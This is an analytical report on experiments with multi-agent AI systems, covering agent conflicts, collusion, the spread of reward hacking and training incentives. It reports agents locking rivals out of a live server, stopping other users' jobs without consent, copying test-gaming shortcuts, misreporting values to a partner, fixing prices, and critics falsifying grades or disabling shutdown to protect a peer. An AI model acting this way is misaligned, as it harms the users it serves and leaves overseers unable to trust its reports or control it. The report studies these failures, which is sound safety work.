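That figure describes only the final stage of each contest. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first locked out its rivals, then restored their access and negotiated, and Anthropic counts these as truces. In its reasoning, one Mythos Preview agent recognised that revoking access might harm "real colleagues" but weighed this against an endless contest that would make the live server unusable. The argument has some merit, since hours of rival installations could do more damage than one lockout,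 but an agent can avoid both by stopping to ask a human.

### What the losers gave up

In many of the truces, the agents apologised in notes attached to their code, removed their sabotage, explained the conflict and asked for human help. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had acted with integrity and that it had behaved badly.

In several episodes with Mythos 5, the agents held a tournament instead. They compared the program's performance in each language, and the losers abandoned their own orders and handed the code to the winner. In one episode, the Rust agent proposed the contest expecting Rust would probably win. In its private reasoning, it called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled" and warned against appearing to choose measurements that suited it.

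*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, objects that two of the three users lost what they had asked for. But only one version could end up running, so two of the orders had to fail whatever the agents did. The commentary's better objection is that the choice belonged to the users, but the agents made it themselves, by a criterion no user had approved.

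Whether a tournament serves the system goal depends on facts the agents didn't have. If a single owner had issued all three orders by mistake and cared most about speed, the fastest version might be the right one. But if the owner's staff could maintain only Go, a winning Rust version would be useless to them. Asking the owner takes longer but works in either case. Anthropic mentions tournaments in only "several episodes", so most of the truces probably took another form. The 98% figure doesn't separate tournaments from other truces.

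The commentary recommends deciding in advance who may change a goal, who may stop the work and who accepts the result, and enforcing those decisions with rules the agents can't rewrite. It also notes that an orchestrator with real control could have prevented this contest by choosing one language before the agents began.

### One agent instructed to defect

In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) gave four agents a common interest and then made one of them work against it. In the main setting, the agents fish from a shared stock. Each round, they negotiate and then choose how much to catch. The stock can last for all 12 rounds of a run if every agent limits its catch, but it collapses if they take too much.

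The defector's prompt assigned it one of six strategies, such as open greed, false promises, threats, or taking too much out of fear that the others would do so first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted several plans for the chosen strategy, scored them, and revised the best one after every round. One greedy plan was to take 25 units a round until the stock ran out in round 7, for an expected total of 145. Each agent in the most successful cooperative groups collected 120 units over the whole run, so the defector could expect to gain from this plan even though it would ruin the resource for everybody.

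Kulshreshtha and colleagues summarise their result as perfect stability when all agents cooperate and collapse within one to seven rounds once one agent defects. The results for individual models fit this summary less neatly. The table shows the share of runs in which the stock lasted all 12 rounds.

| Model | Four cooperative agents | One defector among the four |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 20% |
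| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80% | 0% |
| Mistral Large | 33% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 0% |

Only the groups running on the two GPT models were perfectly stable without a defector. Groups running on Mistral 7B exhausted the stock after about one round with or without a defector, so their failure is not evidence about conflicting goals.

Greedy agents and those that rushed to take their share first caused the fastest collapses, while agents that made false promises took longer to exhaust the stock. In the 2026 version of the paper, Kulshreshtha and colleagues add that defences based on language models detected some of these strategies but largely missed others.

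The researchers instructed the defector to defect, so the study measures how much damage a defector can do but not how often an agent becomes one. The study also let every agent catch more than the group had agreed. A cap on each agent's catch, like the limit that Heng's scaffold enforced on commands, would have stopped the greedy defector, whatever its goal.

### One agent per user

A shared resource can also go to waste when every agent serves an honest user with a reasonable request. Paliskara and colleagues tested this in 77 scenarios with five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. They compared a single agent serving all the users with a team of separate agents that could exchange messages.

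In the first of their four settings, researchers' agents share an overnight budget of tokens. In one scenario, four researchers have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens in total, but the budget is 100 million. In the second setting, four developers each want a software change tested and merged before a release, but there isn't enough test-machine time for all four. In the third, urgent patients call a fully booked clinic. The clinic can see one of them in time only by moving a routine appointment, and this counts as a success only if both patients end up with a booking. The table gives each result as a percentage of the best achievable result.

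| Setting | Opus 5, one agent for everyone | Opus 5, one per user | Sonnet 5, one agent for everyone | Sonnet 5, one per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth setting, a group orders a meal or books a trip together, and one member makes a special request, such as paying more than an even share so that the others pay less. The single agent honoured that request about twice as often as the team did.

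These teams lost more through inaction and waste than through sabotage. On the token budget, as teams grew from four members to sixteen, the share of agents that took any action fell from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol and from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5. Large teams also spent tokens on jobs that never finished, the behaviour most strongly associated with their lower scores. For example, if two jobs each need 60 million tokens and the budget is 100 million, splitting it evenly may leave both unfinished.

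In the clinic, agents conceded too easily. When Opus 5's agents missed a deadline, they had usually booked the urgent patient for a later day to avoid moving a routine appointment. They seldom failed for lack of information. Even in the half of scenarios where the facts about a patient's urgency arrived over several calls, some agent eventually had all the facts for 80% of the patients whom Opus 5's teams failed. Opus 5's teams succeeded more often when agents could share only the clinic's notes and calendar (81.0%) than when they could also message one another (69.5%).

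On the token budget, agents running on the GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode on average. Sonnet 5's agents did so 0.59 times, and Opus 5's never did. Episodes with this interference usually scored higher than other episodes of the same scenario, so a measure of total output can reward conduct that the affected users would resent. A Claude model judged whether a peer agent had consented, and the researchers didn't check its judgements against human judgements.

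### Leaders, priorities and unread messages

Paliskara and colleagues then tried to fix the teams, and different settings needed different fixes. In the token-budget setting, adding a leader with no jobs of its own raised the score at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. When they also told the leader to rank jobs strictly by value, teams serving four or eight users did better than a single agent, but the largest teams did not.

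The leader helped even when it could only give advice and the other agents could still change jobs. This is a counterexample to the commentary's view that an orchestrator works because it holds rules that the agents can't rewrite. The users in this test had told their agents to accept the leader's decision, and that instruction was apparently enough. It might not be enough for agents like those in the migration experiment, which had already begun to treat one another as enemies.

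For the software release, a leader without clear priorities made matters worse. The table shows the hardest scenario, with only one test machine.

| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Team with no extra help | 65% | 55% |
| Leader without guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Charter, no leader | 81% | 58% |
| Release manager's priority order, no leader | 97% | 67% |
| Priority order and told to drop the last change, no leader | 83% | 95% |
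| Leader, priority order and the last change dropped | 95% | 96% |
| One agent for everyone | 79% | 79% |

The charter told the agents to treat the four changes as one release and agree early on an order. This test comes closest to separating the effect of incompatible goals from the effect of dividing the work among several agents, because the agents shared a purpose but remained separate. With the charter, the Opus 5 team did about as well as a single agent, while the Sonnet 5 team hardly improved. The charter also contained practical advice on setting the order, so the common purpose may not explain all of Opus 5's gain. Telling the team the actual order helped far more, but the single agent never received that order, so comparing the two is unfair. Those tests also had only four or five runs per scenario. Heavy token use limits such experiments. One pass through MAMUBench, the benchmark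 that Paliskara and colleagues made from 74 of their scenarios, takes about 3.4 billion tokens with an Opus 5 team.

In the clinic, a few instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5's teams from 70.5% to 95.3% and that of Sonnet 5's teams from 65.3% to 91.8%. The researchers told the agents not to pass urgent patients off to a waiting list or another service, to act on information from other callers, and to make the booking before ending the call.

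For group orders, letting only a leader place the order worked no better than rerunning the failed episodes, because the agent placing the order often did so before reading its messages. In at least 94% of the episodes in which a team placed an order, that agent had been sent the special request or already knew of it, but the request was in its context when it ordered in only 47 to 67% of them. Paliskara and colleagues therefore blocked the order until the agent had read all its waiting messages. With Opus 5, this fixed 73% of the failed episodes, compared with 45.5% for a plain rerun. With Sonnet 5, it fixed 62%, compared with 30%.

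### What applies to subagents of one orchestrator

Agents that serve different people have no system goal unless somebody supplies one. When one of these agents gives up its share of the token budget, the researcher it serves loses, and a division that produces less in total may still be fairer. Subagents of a single orchestrator have no users of their own, so the orchestrator can cancel an assignment or correct contradictory orders without wronging anyone. People with competing requests need to negotiate or accept somebody's authority over all of them.

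The findings about fairness and consent therefore matter much less inside a composite system with one owner. The finding about unread messages still applies, because an agent can act too early no matter whom it serves. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* describes a security subagent that finds a flaw affecting another subagent's analysis of the software's design. The orchestrator has to notice the connection and tell the other subagent about the flaw, and important details often get lost after several handoffs. A scaffold could prevent some of these failures by refusing a component's final changes until that component has read its messages, but this won't help if the orchestrator never sends the message.

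Clear priorities should also help subagents. An orchestrator, like the single agent in these experiments, has all the requests in one context, but its subagents do not. If they share a budget, each needs instructions on which work takes priority when the budget runs short.

The sabotage in the migration experiment applies less directly to parallel coders under an orchestrator. The agents in that experiment didn't know about one another, could all change the same running program, and had administrator rights. Parallel coders often know little about each other too, and may edit the same files, but the scaffold can withhold the permissions they would need to lock each other out. They also report back to the orchestrator, which would have a chance to spot the contradiction in the bookshop coders' dispute over the address column. Agents that work as long-term peers have no step at which someone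 compares their orders.

### Do stronger models settle conflicts better?

The step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5 suggests that they do, but the evidence doesn't isolate the effect of capability, because newer models also differ in how their developers trained them to behave. Anthropic concludes that the ability to make peace doesn't simply improve with other abilities, because its Mythos models often locked rivals out before negotiating. A more capable agent can lock out rivals or make peace faster.

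The truce rate may also depend on the opponent. A Mythos 5 agent that proposed a truce was addressing two copies of itself, which shared its inclination to accept one. It is not known how the agent would fare against a rival that keeps fighting.

Paliskara and colleagues' results don't show a steady improvement either. On the token budget, Opus 5's teams did better than Sonnet 5's, but Opus 5 also had the larger gap between a single agent and a team (34 points, compared with 20). In the clinic, when each patient gave all the facts in one call, Sonnet 5's teams succeeded 85% of the time and Opus 5's only 71%. When the facts arrived in pieces, GPT-5.6-sol was the best of the five models as a single agent, at 92.6%, but fell to 56.9% in a team, the largest drop. In the fishing experiment, the larger Llama model kept the stock alive far more often than the smaller one when everybody cooperated,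 but neither ever did with a defector present.

Agents that are good at reaching agreements are not always good for the people affected, as Anthropic also found when agents in a simulated market agreed to keep prices up. When agents have conflicting orders, a better measure than the truce rate would be the share of episodes in which they consulted a human before locking anyone out.

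## Experiments on collusion and the spread of rule-breaking

Agents that settle their conflicts can still collude against their owner's goal. Researchers have looked for collusion in shared work, markets and code review, but they use the word for quite different behaviour. Some researchers told their agents to form a coalition, some rewarded results that a coalition makes easier to get, and some only gave the agents an opportunity to collude. In several experiments, one agent copied another without any joint plan.

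### Measuring what a coalition costs

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures collusion by what agents do as well as by what they say. It sets up each task as a distributed constraint optimisation problem (DCOP). Each agent makes certain choices, such as which job to take, from a fixed list of options. The group's score, F, is the sum of several scoring functions, each of which depends on some of these choices. The agents talk and then choose once, so a researcher can calculate what the group would have scored if some of them had chosen differently.

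The group's regret is F(x\*) − F(x), where x\* is the best set of choices and x is the set the agents made. Nakamura and colleagues call a coalition collusive if its choices cause at least some threshold Δ of this regret. Two incompetent agents could also reach that threshold, so a second measure, coalition advantage, is used to show who benefits. One agent's regret is the number of points it could have gained by changing only its own choice. Coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside the coalition minus the average regret of its members.

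Suppose three coders at the bookshop must each take one of four jobs. The table shows how many points each coder would earn for the group in each job. If two coders take the same job, each loses 10 points.

| | Payments | Search | Help page | Logo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A | 4 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Coder B | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Coder C | 3 | 9 | 2 | 1 |

The best plan gives payments to A, the help page to B and search to C, for 18 points. But A wants search, and B backs up A's false claim that only the logo is still available. A ends up with search, B with the help page and C with the logo. The group scores 12 points, so its overall regret is 6. Neither A nor B could do better by switching alone, so their regret is 0. C could have gained 2 points by taking payments, so the coalition advantage is 2.

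A low coalition advantage doesn't rule out a successful coalition. If C had seen through the lie and taken payments, the advantage would have been 0, even though A would still have taken the job C does best and the group would still have lost 4 points.

### Talk without action

Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents in each team a private channel, without any hint that they should collude. They compared these teams with teams that had only a public channel. In a separate condition, they told the pair to maximise its own joint score. A language model rated the messages for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5.

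| Change from having no private channel | Channel only | Channel and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose messages rated at least 1 point higher | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude unprompted, but an increase in 11 of 19 models is weak evidence, because about half would show some increase by chance. Across all 19, the channel raised the advantage by an average of 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect may be zero. The channel did reliably raise the rating of the messages by 0.51 points, a small change on a scale where a 2 can still mean normal cooperation. In one message that they present as unprompted collusion, an agent suggests that the pair avoid duplicating work, which would help everybody. The channel also gave the pair more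 chances to talk, so the effect may not come from secrecy.

The channel's effect may differ for some models. In a larger test of 50 paired runs with GPT-4.1-mini, the channel raised the coalition advantage by 2.18, though the researchers chose that model because its first result was high. Larger models generally gained less from the channel than smaller ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had a low coalition advantage in all three simulated workplaces, even when told to collude.

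Agents running on Kimi K2 discussed how to favour their coalition but often chose jobs that didn't favour it, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Letting them choose first hardly helped, so they had passed up better options that were still open. A monitor that reads only messages would overestimate the harm such agents do.

### Who can talk to whom

In some tests, colluding agents tried to influence the rest of the team, for example by claiming to be the organiser. With GPT-4.1-mini, this cut the coalition's average regret from 6.6 to 3.2 in a star network, where every message passes through one central agent, but raised it from 4.3 to 6.7 in a randomly connected one. The colluders sometimes did worse because they both went for the same attractive job. No tactic worked in every network. Each average came from only five runs.

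False rumours spread more predictably. In most kinds of network, belief in the false claim that one colleague was away all week rose with the number of agents repeating it. When each agent spread a rumour about a different colleague, fewer agents believed the rumours in star networks and in networks where everyone could talk to everyone. Any two agents in these networks are at most two links apart, so they can easily check a claim. Giving every agent the colleague's true calendar reduced acceptance of the false claim from 8 of 40 cases to none.

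A coalition's power also depends on what its members control. In a simulated hospital, agents told to sabotage the group generally did more damage if one of them distributed the supplies. Nakamura and colleagues had a model read the agents' private messages and post any collusive plans publicly, which cut the advantage of agents told to collude from 3.80 to 0.42.

### Sellers that are supposed to compete

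Agents in a market have a reason to collude even when nobody tells them to. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a pricing game where all paid the same wholesale price and each had to maximise its own profit. In the standard version of such a game, buyers choose the cheapest seller, so competition should push prices down to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct channel, they used the public listings to match one another's prices to the penny. The agreement on minimum prices is the clearest evidence of collusion. Matching prices alone doesn't prove it, because fully competitive sellers would also charge the same price.

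In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar game with three sellers, a cost of 10 and ten rounds. If all three charge 15, they split the profit and each earns about 1.67 a round, or 16.7 in total. A seller that drops to 14 earns 4 that round, but nothing afterwards if its rivals respond by cutting their prices to cost. High prices can therefore last without any agreement, as long as each seller expects this response.

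Huang and colleagues counted a run as collusive if prices rose over time or stayed at 15 or more. This happened in one of five runs with a basic prompt, none of five when the prompt also recommended valuing long-term returns, and three of five when it added a patient, reward-seeking personality. With so few runs, the differences could be due to chance.

In another of their experiments, three agents needed a total of 30 hours of computing, but only 20 hours were cheap. An agent that finished a stage of its work could move another agent to the front of the queue. In four of six runs, the first agent did this for the third, sometimes explaining that it wanted an ally. It never did this for the second, which was already next in line. When the favour was free, the first and third agents tended to use up the cheap hours, and the second could not finish. Charging $80 for the favour made the alliance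 temporary.

Private incentives can also lead one agent to deceive another without any coalition. Huang and colleagues told two simulated drones to maximise the team's score first and their own second. One drone reported target values to the other, and in all eight runs it misreported some of them. In the run they describe in detail, it kept the most valuable target each round and steered its partner to the second-best, so the team lost no points. This account follows the paper's text, because the accompanying table seems to have the true and reported values swapped.

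Similar agents don't always cooperate, though. Anthropic tested agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate but each is tempted to betray the other. The agents could talk, but they all defected at the same time and lowered their own rewards. These games are most relevant to composite systems that reward each component separately, because subagents with no profits of their own have much less to gain from a cartel.

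### One accepted shortcut

Rule-breaking can spread even among agents with nothing to gain from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this, with 20,111 submissions. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail that test. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete.

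When agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% broke the rule. In teams that shared a record of one another's work, 33% broke it in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Lone agents given this sentence broke the rule in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and without the sentence broke it in 4 of 68. The team instructions prohibited the shortcut but also suggested that it would be accepted.

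In later rounds, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted shortcut broke the rule, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The records they saw came from live teams, so part of the gap may arise because some problems were easier to cheat on, both for the teammate and for the agent reading the record. Vaid removed this complication by planting records with different numbers of accepted shortcuts. The table shows the share of agents that then broke the rule.

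| Model | No shortcut | One shortcut | Three shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never broke the rule, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a shortcut that had been accepted. Other Claude models have copied cheats. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) showed models ten pieces of code from an agent that had learned to cheat in training. Claude Opus 4.7 copied the cheat in 85% of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. The two studies used different models and different cheats, so they don't support a ranking of the companies.

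### Rejections and warnings

Vaid then added an AI reviewer, which approved only 1 of 172 shortcuts. Of the 172 workers that saw these submissions, 59 broke the rule themselves, although nearly all the submissions were labelled as rejected. The 59 are attempts, and a reviewer this strict would probably have rejected most of them too. But the record still contained code that passed the faulty test, which honest workers did not have. Vaid did not test whether removing rejected work from the record would stop the copying.

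Labels reduced copying. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the agent responsible, copying fell from 96% to 68%. A note that the test was faulty cut copying from 86% to 44% with GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% with GPT-5.6 Luna.

Warnings from honest teammates worked best when they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents broke the rule if the record had not labelled the shortcut, compared with 82% if the record had labelled it as accepted. Repeating the warning also helped. With one unlabelled shortcut in the record, 61 of 80 agents broke the rule without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. A similar note in the record had almost no effect, perhaps because it appeared next to code that had failed.

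### Spread through 256 agents

To test how far one agent's cheating could spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the previous work of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, 64 planted agents always submitted honest work, and the record did not label any work as accepted. The share of the other agents that broke the rule rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. The share was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, the final share was 12%.

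Copying may not explain the whole rise. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents broke the rule after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none of those who saw an empty record. The rule-breaking also did not carry over to a second problem, where all 3,055 of the networks' submissions followed the rule. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported a similar spread, without a planted cheater, in a swarm of 100 mathematics agents at Google DeepMind, where one agent's exploit reached the rest within 27 minutes.

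### Copying without colluding

In collusion, each agent's choice depends on what it expects from the others, but Vaid's agents did not need such expectations to copy a shortcut. All 84 agents copied the accepted shortcut when the record presented it as a teammate's work, and 72 of 84 still did when the record presented the same code as their own earlier attempt. Most of the copying therefore didn't depend on having a peer. A chat message in which the cheater recommended the shortcut made no difference.

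AI agents can become more likely to break a rule after hearing news about a peer, even when the news contains nothing to copy. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models choose suppliers under a regulation that required environmental certification. Certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much. The models committed many more violations when told whether another agent had been fined or had escaped an audit, although the two agents had no contact and no common plan.

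Closing or monitoring private channels can disrupt a coalition, but shortcuts spread through the shared record, which the team needs for its ordinary work. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, so that shortcuts aren't recorded as successes.

### Critics that protect the agents they grade

In *Studying Coordination and Collusion in Multi-Agent LLM Code Reviews* (2025), six of seven models submitted impaired code for peer review when given an incentive to do so, while GPT-5 largely refused.

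Critics may also protect a worker without any incentive to do so. Potter and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to grade another agent's work or to manage the server that stored its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Grading honestly or following the server instructions would lead to the other agent's shutdown or deletion. The researchers measured how often the models falsified their assessments, disabled the shutdown mechanism, behaved honestly only when they believed that people were watching, or copied the weights elsewhere. They also varied the pair's working history, from trusting to uncooperative. Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist who worked on the study, said that the prompt did not mention protecting the peer (Fortune, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026).

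An independent replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, repeated the main tests on five of the models. In most scenarios it confirmed that critics protected a peer more often when the two had worked well together. The size of the effect was less consistent, with rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 within 10 percentage points of the original but some for Gemini 3 Flash more than 20 points away. Some models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, openly refused tasks because they considered the shutdown unethical, which is much easier for an owner to respond to than a false grade.

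This protection isn't collusion in the strict sense, because the worker neither asks for help nor offers anything in return. It may not reflect loyalty to other AI systems either. When the replication replaced the worker with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, the four tested models protected the person about as often as they had protected the agent. The critics knew their history with the worker and the consequences of a low grade. A scaffold could withhold that information from a critic that only has to judge the work, but neither study tested whether the critic would then grade more honestly.

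## How training shapes what each component pursues

The critics that protected their colleagues had no instruction to do so, which suggests that the tendency came partly from their training. Developers now also train models specifically for teamwork, usually by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score called the reward, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. A team produces one result, so the developer has to decide what reward each component should receive for it.

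### Dividing the credit for one result

The credit-assignment problem, which *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) traces to Marvin Minsky's work in 1961, is the problem of working out which actions led to a result. It is hard even with one agent, because a success may depend on any of the many actions before it. With several agents, a win or a loss probably contains too little information to show which agents were responsible.

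Suppose the bookshop's developer wants to train the reviewer. If the reviewer approves everything unread, the team's file is correct in 80% of attempts. She could give the reviewer the team reward, which is 1 for a correct file and 0 otherwise. She could reward it for its own role, such as 0.1 for each fault it reports, up to a maximum of 1. Or she could reward it for its estimated contribution, which is the team's success rate minus the success rate when the same jobs are rerun without the reviewer. The table gives the average reward for four kinds of behaviour, using invented numbers.

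| What the reviewer does | Correct files | Team reward | Role reward | Estimated contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything unread | 80% | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Reads the code and reports one real fault | 90% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reports ten trivial faults, which distract the coder | 70% | 0.7 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| Hides the coder's tests, then runs them itself and reports one fault | 90% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

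The average team reward is only 0.1 higher when the reviewer reads than when it doesn't. Each attempt returns just a 1 or a 0, so it would take about 100 attempts with reading and 100 without for the difference to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance. If the coder improves until the success rates are 98% without reading and 99% with it, it would take about 1,200 of each. The reviewer then receives a high reward even when it does nothing, and free-riding becomes the better choice if a penalty on long answers lowers its reward by more than 0.01. Giving every component the full team reward avoids the problem with shared output that Holmström identified, but it doesn't make a small contribution easier to detect.

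The role reward is easier to learn from, but it encourages the reviewer to invent faults. The estimated contribution avoids both problems if each rerun keeps the same plan and code, because any change in the result then comes from the reviewer. However, it requires an extra run for each component and can reward a component for making itself hard to replace. In the last row, the reviewer has moved the coder's tests to a folder that only the reviewer can open. The team does no better than with an honest reviewer, but it now succeeds only half the time when the reviewer is removed.

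The Cooperative AI Foundation expects similar behaviour wherever training rewards agents for their apparent share of the work. For example, agents might exaggerate what they did, or disguise it so that others cannot take the credit. These are predictions about future training, and the foundation reports no actual cases.

### Lazy agents

A component can also learn to do nothing before it has had a chance to become useful. Suppose the reviewer's clumsy first interventions lower the team's success rate from 80% to 60%. Training then rewards the reviewer more for staying silent than for reviewing, even if with practice it could eventually raise the rate to 90%. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes this as the lazy-agent problem, in which training can discourage a second agent from exploring once the first has learned a useful way of working, because the second agent's experiments would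 worsen the first's results.

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) found a similar pattern in ReMA, a language-model system that trains two agents together, one to think about how to approach a problem and the other to do the reasoning. The study estimated each agent's influence by how much its steps changed the reasoning that followed. After training, the reasoning agent had much less influence than its partner, a wider gap than between untrained agents built on the same model. A prompt that discouraged trivial responses helped only partly.

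The comparison with untrained agents is good evidence that training produced the imbalance. But an agent's influence is different from its usefulness, because an agent may do its job by confirming a correct answer without changing anything, and an agent that introduces an error can have a large influence.

### A planner rewarded by the critic

Role-specific rewards are meant to give each component a clearer signal, but a recent system shows where they can go wrong. *SAGE* (Peng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a challenger that invents problems, a planner that outlines a solution, a solver that follows the plan, and a critic that grades the problems and plans. All four are the same model with different prompts, so training one changes the others.

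| Role | Reward |
|---|---|
| Challenger | ⅓ problem quality + ⅓ difficulty + ⅓ format |
| Planner | ½ plan score + ½ format |
| Solver | 0.2 plan score + 0.6 correctness + 0.2 format |
| Critic | Format only |

Each term runs from 0 to 1. The plan score and problem quality are the critic's ratings out of 10, rescaled to this range. Correctness comes from an outside check, such as a known answer or tests. Format measures whether the output uses the required labels. Difficulty is the share of the solver's attempts that fail. The challenger gets no credit for difficulty if the critic rates the problem below 0.7, which discourages it from writing impossible problems. If a plan scores below 0.3, the solver works without it.

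The planner's reward does not depend on whether the solver succeeds. Suppose plan A looks thorough and gets 10 out of 10, but the solver succeeds with it only half the time. Plan B is terse and gets 4, which rescales to 0.33, but the solver succeeds with it 80% of the time. With perfect formatting, the planner earns 1.00 for A and 0.67 for B, while the solver earns an average of 0.70 with A and 0.75 with B. Training therefore pushes the planner towards plan A, even though the solver does better with plan B.

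The format term does little to prevent this. The training method compares each reward with the average for the same role, so once every plan is correctly formatted, the format half of the reward cancels out and only the critic's score distinguishes one plan from another.

An accurate critic would keep the planner useful, and the critic's prompt reserves the highest marks for plans that should lead to a correct solution. But the critic is rewarded only for format, so nothing directly trains it to predict which plans will work. Sharing one model could help, since training the solver to be correct may also improve the critic's judgement. It could also hurt if the planner and critic both learn to favor plans that sound good.

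Peng and colleagues measured whether the whole system got better at mathematics and programming. Averaged over nine benchmarks, the score rose from 40.4% to 42.0% for one small model, from 47.6% to 50.1% for a larger one and from 55.7% to 55.9% for a newer one. They then repeated the first model's training with one role left untrained. Leaving the critic untrained removed the whole gain, and leaving the solver untrained lowered the score to 38.2%, below the original model's. They did not test leaving the planner untrained, or whether the plans with the highest marks helped the solver most.

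In Peng and colleagues' experiment, the model's accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 69.5% and fell to 61.6% by step 240, while the challenger's pool of accepted problems grew to more than 20,000. They suggest that the model had become too specialised in its own problems. A critic that had begun accepting lower-quality problems could also produce this pattern, and having people grade a sample of the problems would help distinguish these explanations.

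An obvious fix is to base part of the planner's reward on the solver's success, but the planner would then lose reward whenever the solver made a mistake while following a good plan. Running the solver with and without each plan would give a fairer estimate of how much the plan helped, but it would take more computing.

### Training only the orchestrator

Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, avoided part of this problem by training only one component. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes an orchestrator that learns when to create subagents and what to assign them. The subagents are copies of the model from an earlier stage of training, and they stay fixed while the orchestrator trains. Moonshot says that training everything at once is unstable, and that rewarding subagents for the team's result would often reinforce the wrong behaviour, because the final answer can be right when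 some subagents worked badly or wrong when some worked well. With the subagents fixed, the orchestrator can treat their reports like the results of any other tool.

The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The last term scores the final result. The first is a bonus for creating subagents. Moonshot added it because orchestrators tended to settle into doing all the work themselves. This bonus can lead the orchestrator to start many subagents without dividing the work usefully, so the second term rewards it for subtasks that the subagents complete. An orchestrator could still increase that reward by handing out trivial subtasks. Moonshot gradually reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so that only the final result counts by the end of training.

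Moonshot also limits the orchestrator by "critical steps", which count its own steps plus those of the slowest subagent at each stage. If the orchestrator takes one step and its three subagents take 4, 6 and 10, the total is 11. Splitting the 10-step task between two subagents that take five steps each lowers the total to 7. Adding ten idle subagents that take three steps each leaves it at 7, so the measure neither rewards nor penalises padding, although *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of the field, says that it does penalise padding.

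Keeping the subagents fixed while the orchestrator trains prevents them from learning to game its training. They also keep any bad habits they already have, so the orchestrator has to learn to work around them. In the bookshop, an orchestrator trained this way could learn to copy the condition about gift addresses into each assignment, but only if the final score penalises files that contain gift addresses.

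Accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose smoothly during Moonshot's training. This shows that the method can work, but not how much of the success came from keeping the subagents fixed. Kimi is the only industrial system in the survey whose developer has explicitly disclosed training an orchestrator by reinforcement learning. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer products with parallel agents, but the survey does not treat this as evidence of how the companies train those agents.

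### Did subagent training make agents defer?

Developers can also train a model for the opposite role, as a subagent. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, OpenAI believes such training was an important reason its agents deferred to one another when a swarm of them attacked another company during a test.

The explanation is plausible. If, in training, almost every message from another agent is a legitimate assignment, a model can earn its reward by doing what other agents ask, without learning to check whether the sender has any authority. Such a model would be a good subagent, but a misbehaving peer could easily recruit it.

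But the agents had other reasons to follow their peers. The foundation thinks the agents were unlikely to find the swarm's messages unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so their peers' example may only have helped them justify what they were doing. The messages also contained attacks that worked, which would be useful even to an agent with no tendency to defer. Vaid's experiments with shortcuts also showed that copying doesn't require deference to a peer.

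Anthropic's agents have also coordinated without permission. The foundation thinks Anthropic probably uses similar subagent training, but this is unconfirmed. The foundation would be less worried if subagent training caused the coordination than if models had learned to coordinate as a general strategy because it helps them complete hard tasks.

OpenAI knows how it trained its models, so its explanation deserves some weight, but it came after the fact. Researchers could test it directly by training two copies of a model identically except for the subagent stage and then placing both among misbehaving peers. They could also vary whether the request came from an orchestrator or an equal, to see whether the model had learned to obey one or both.

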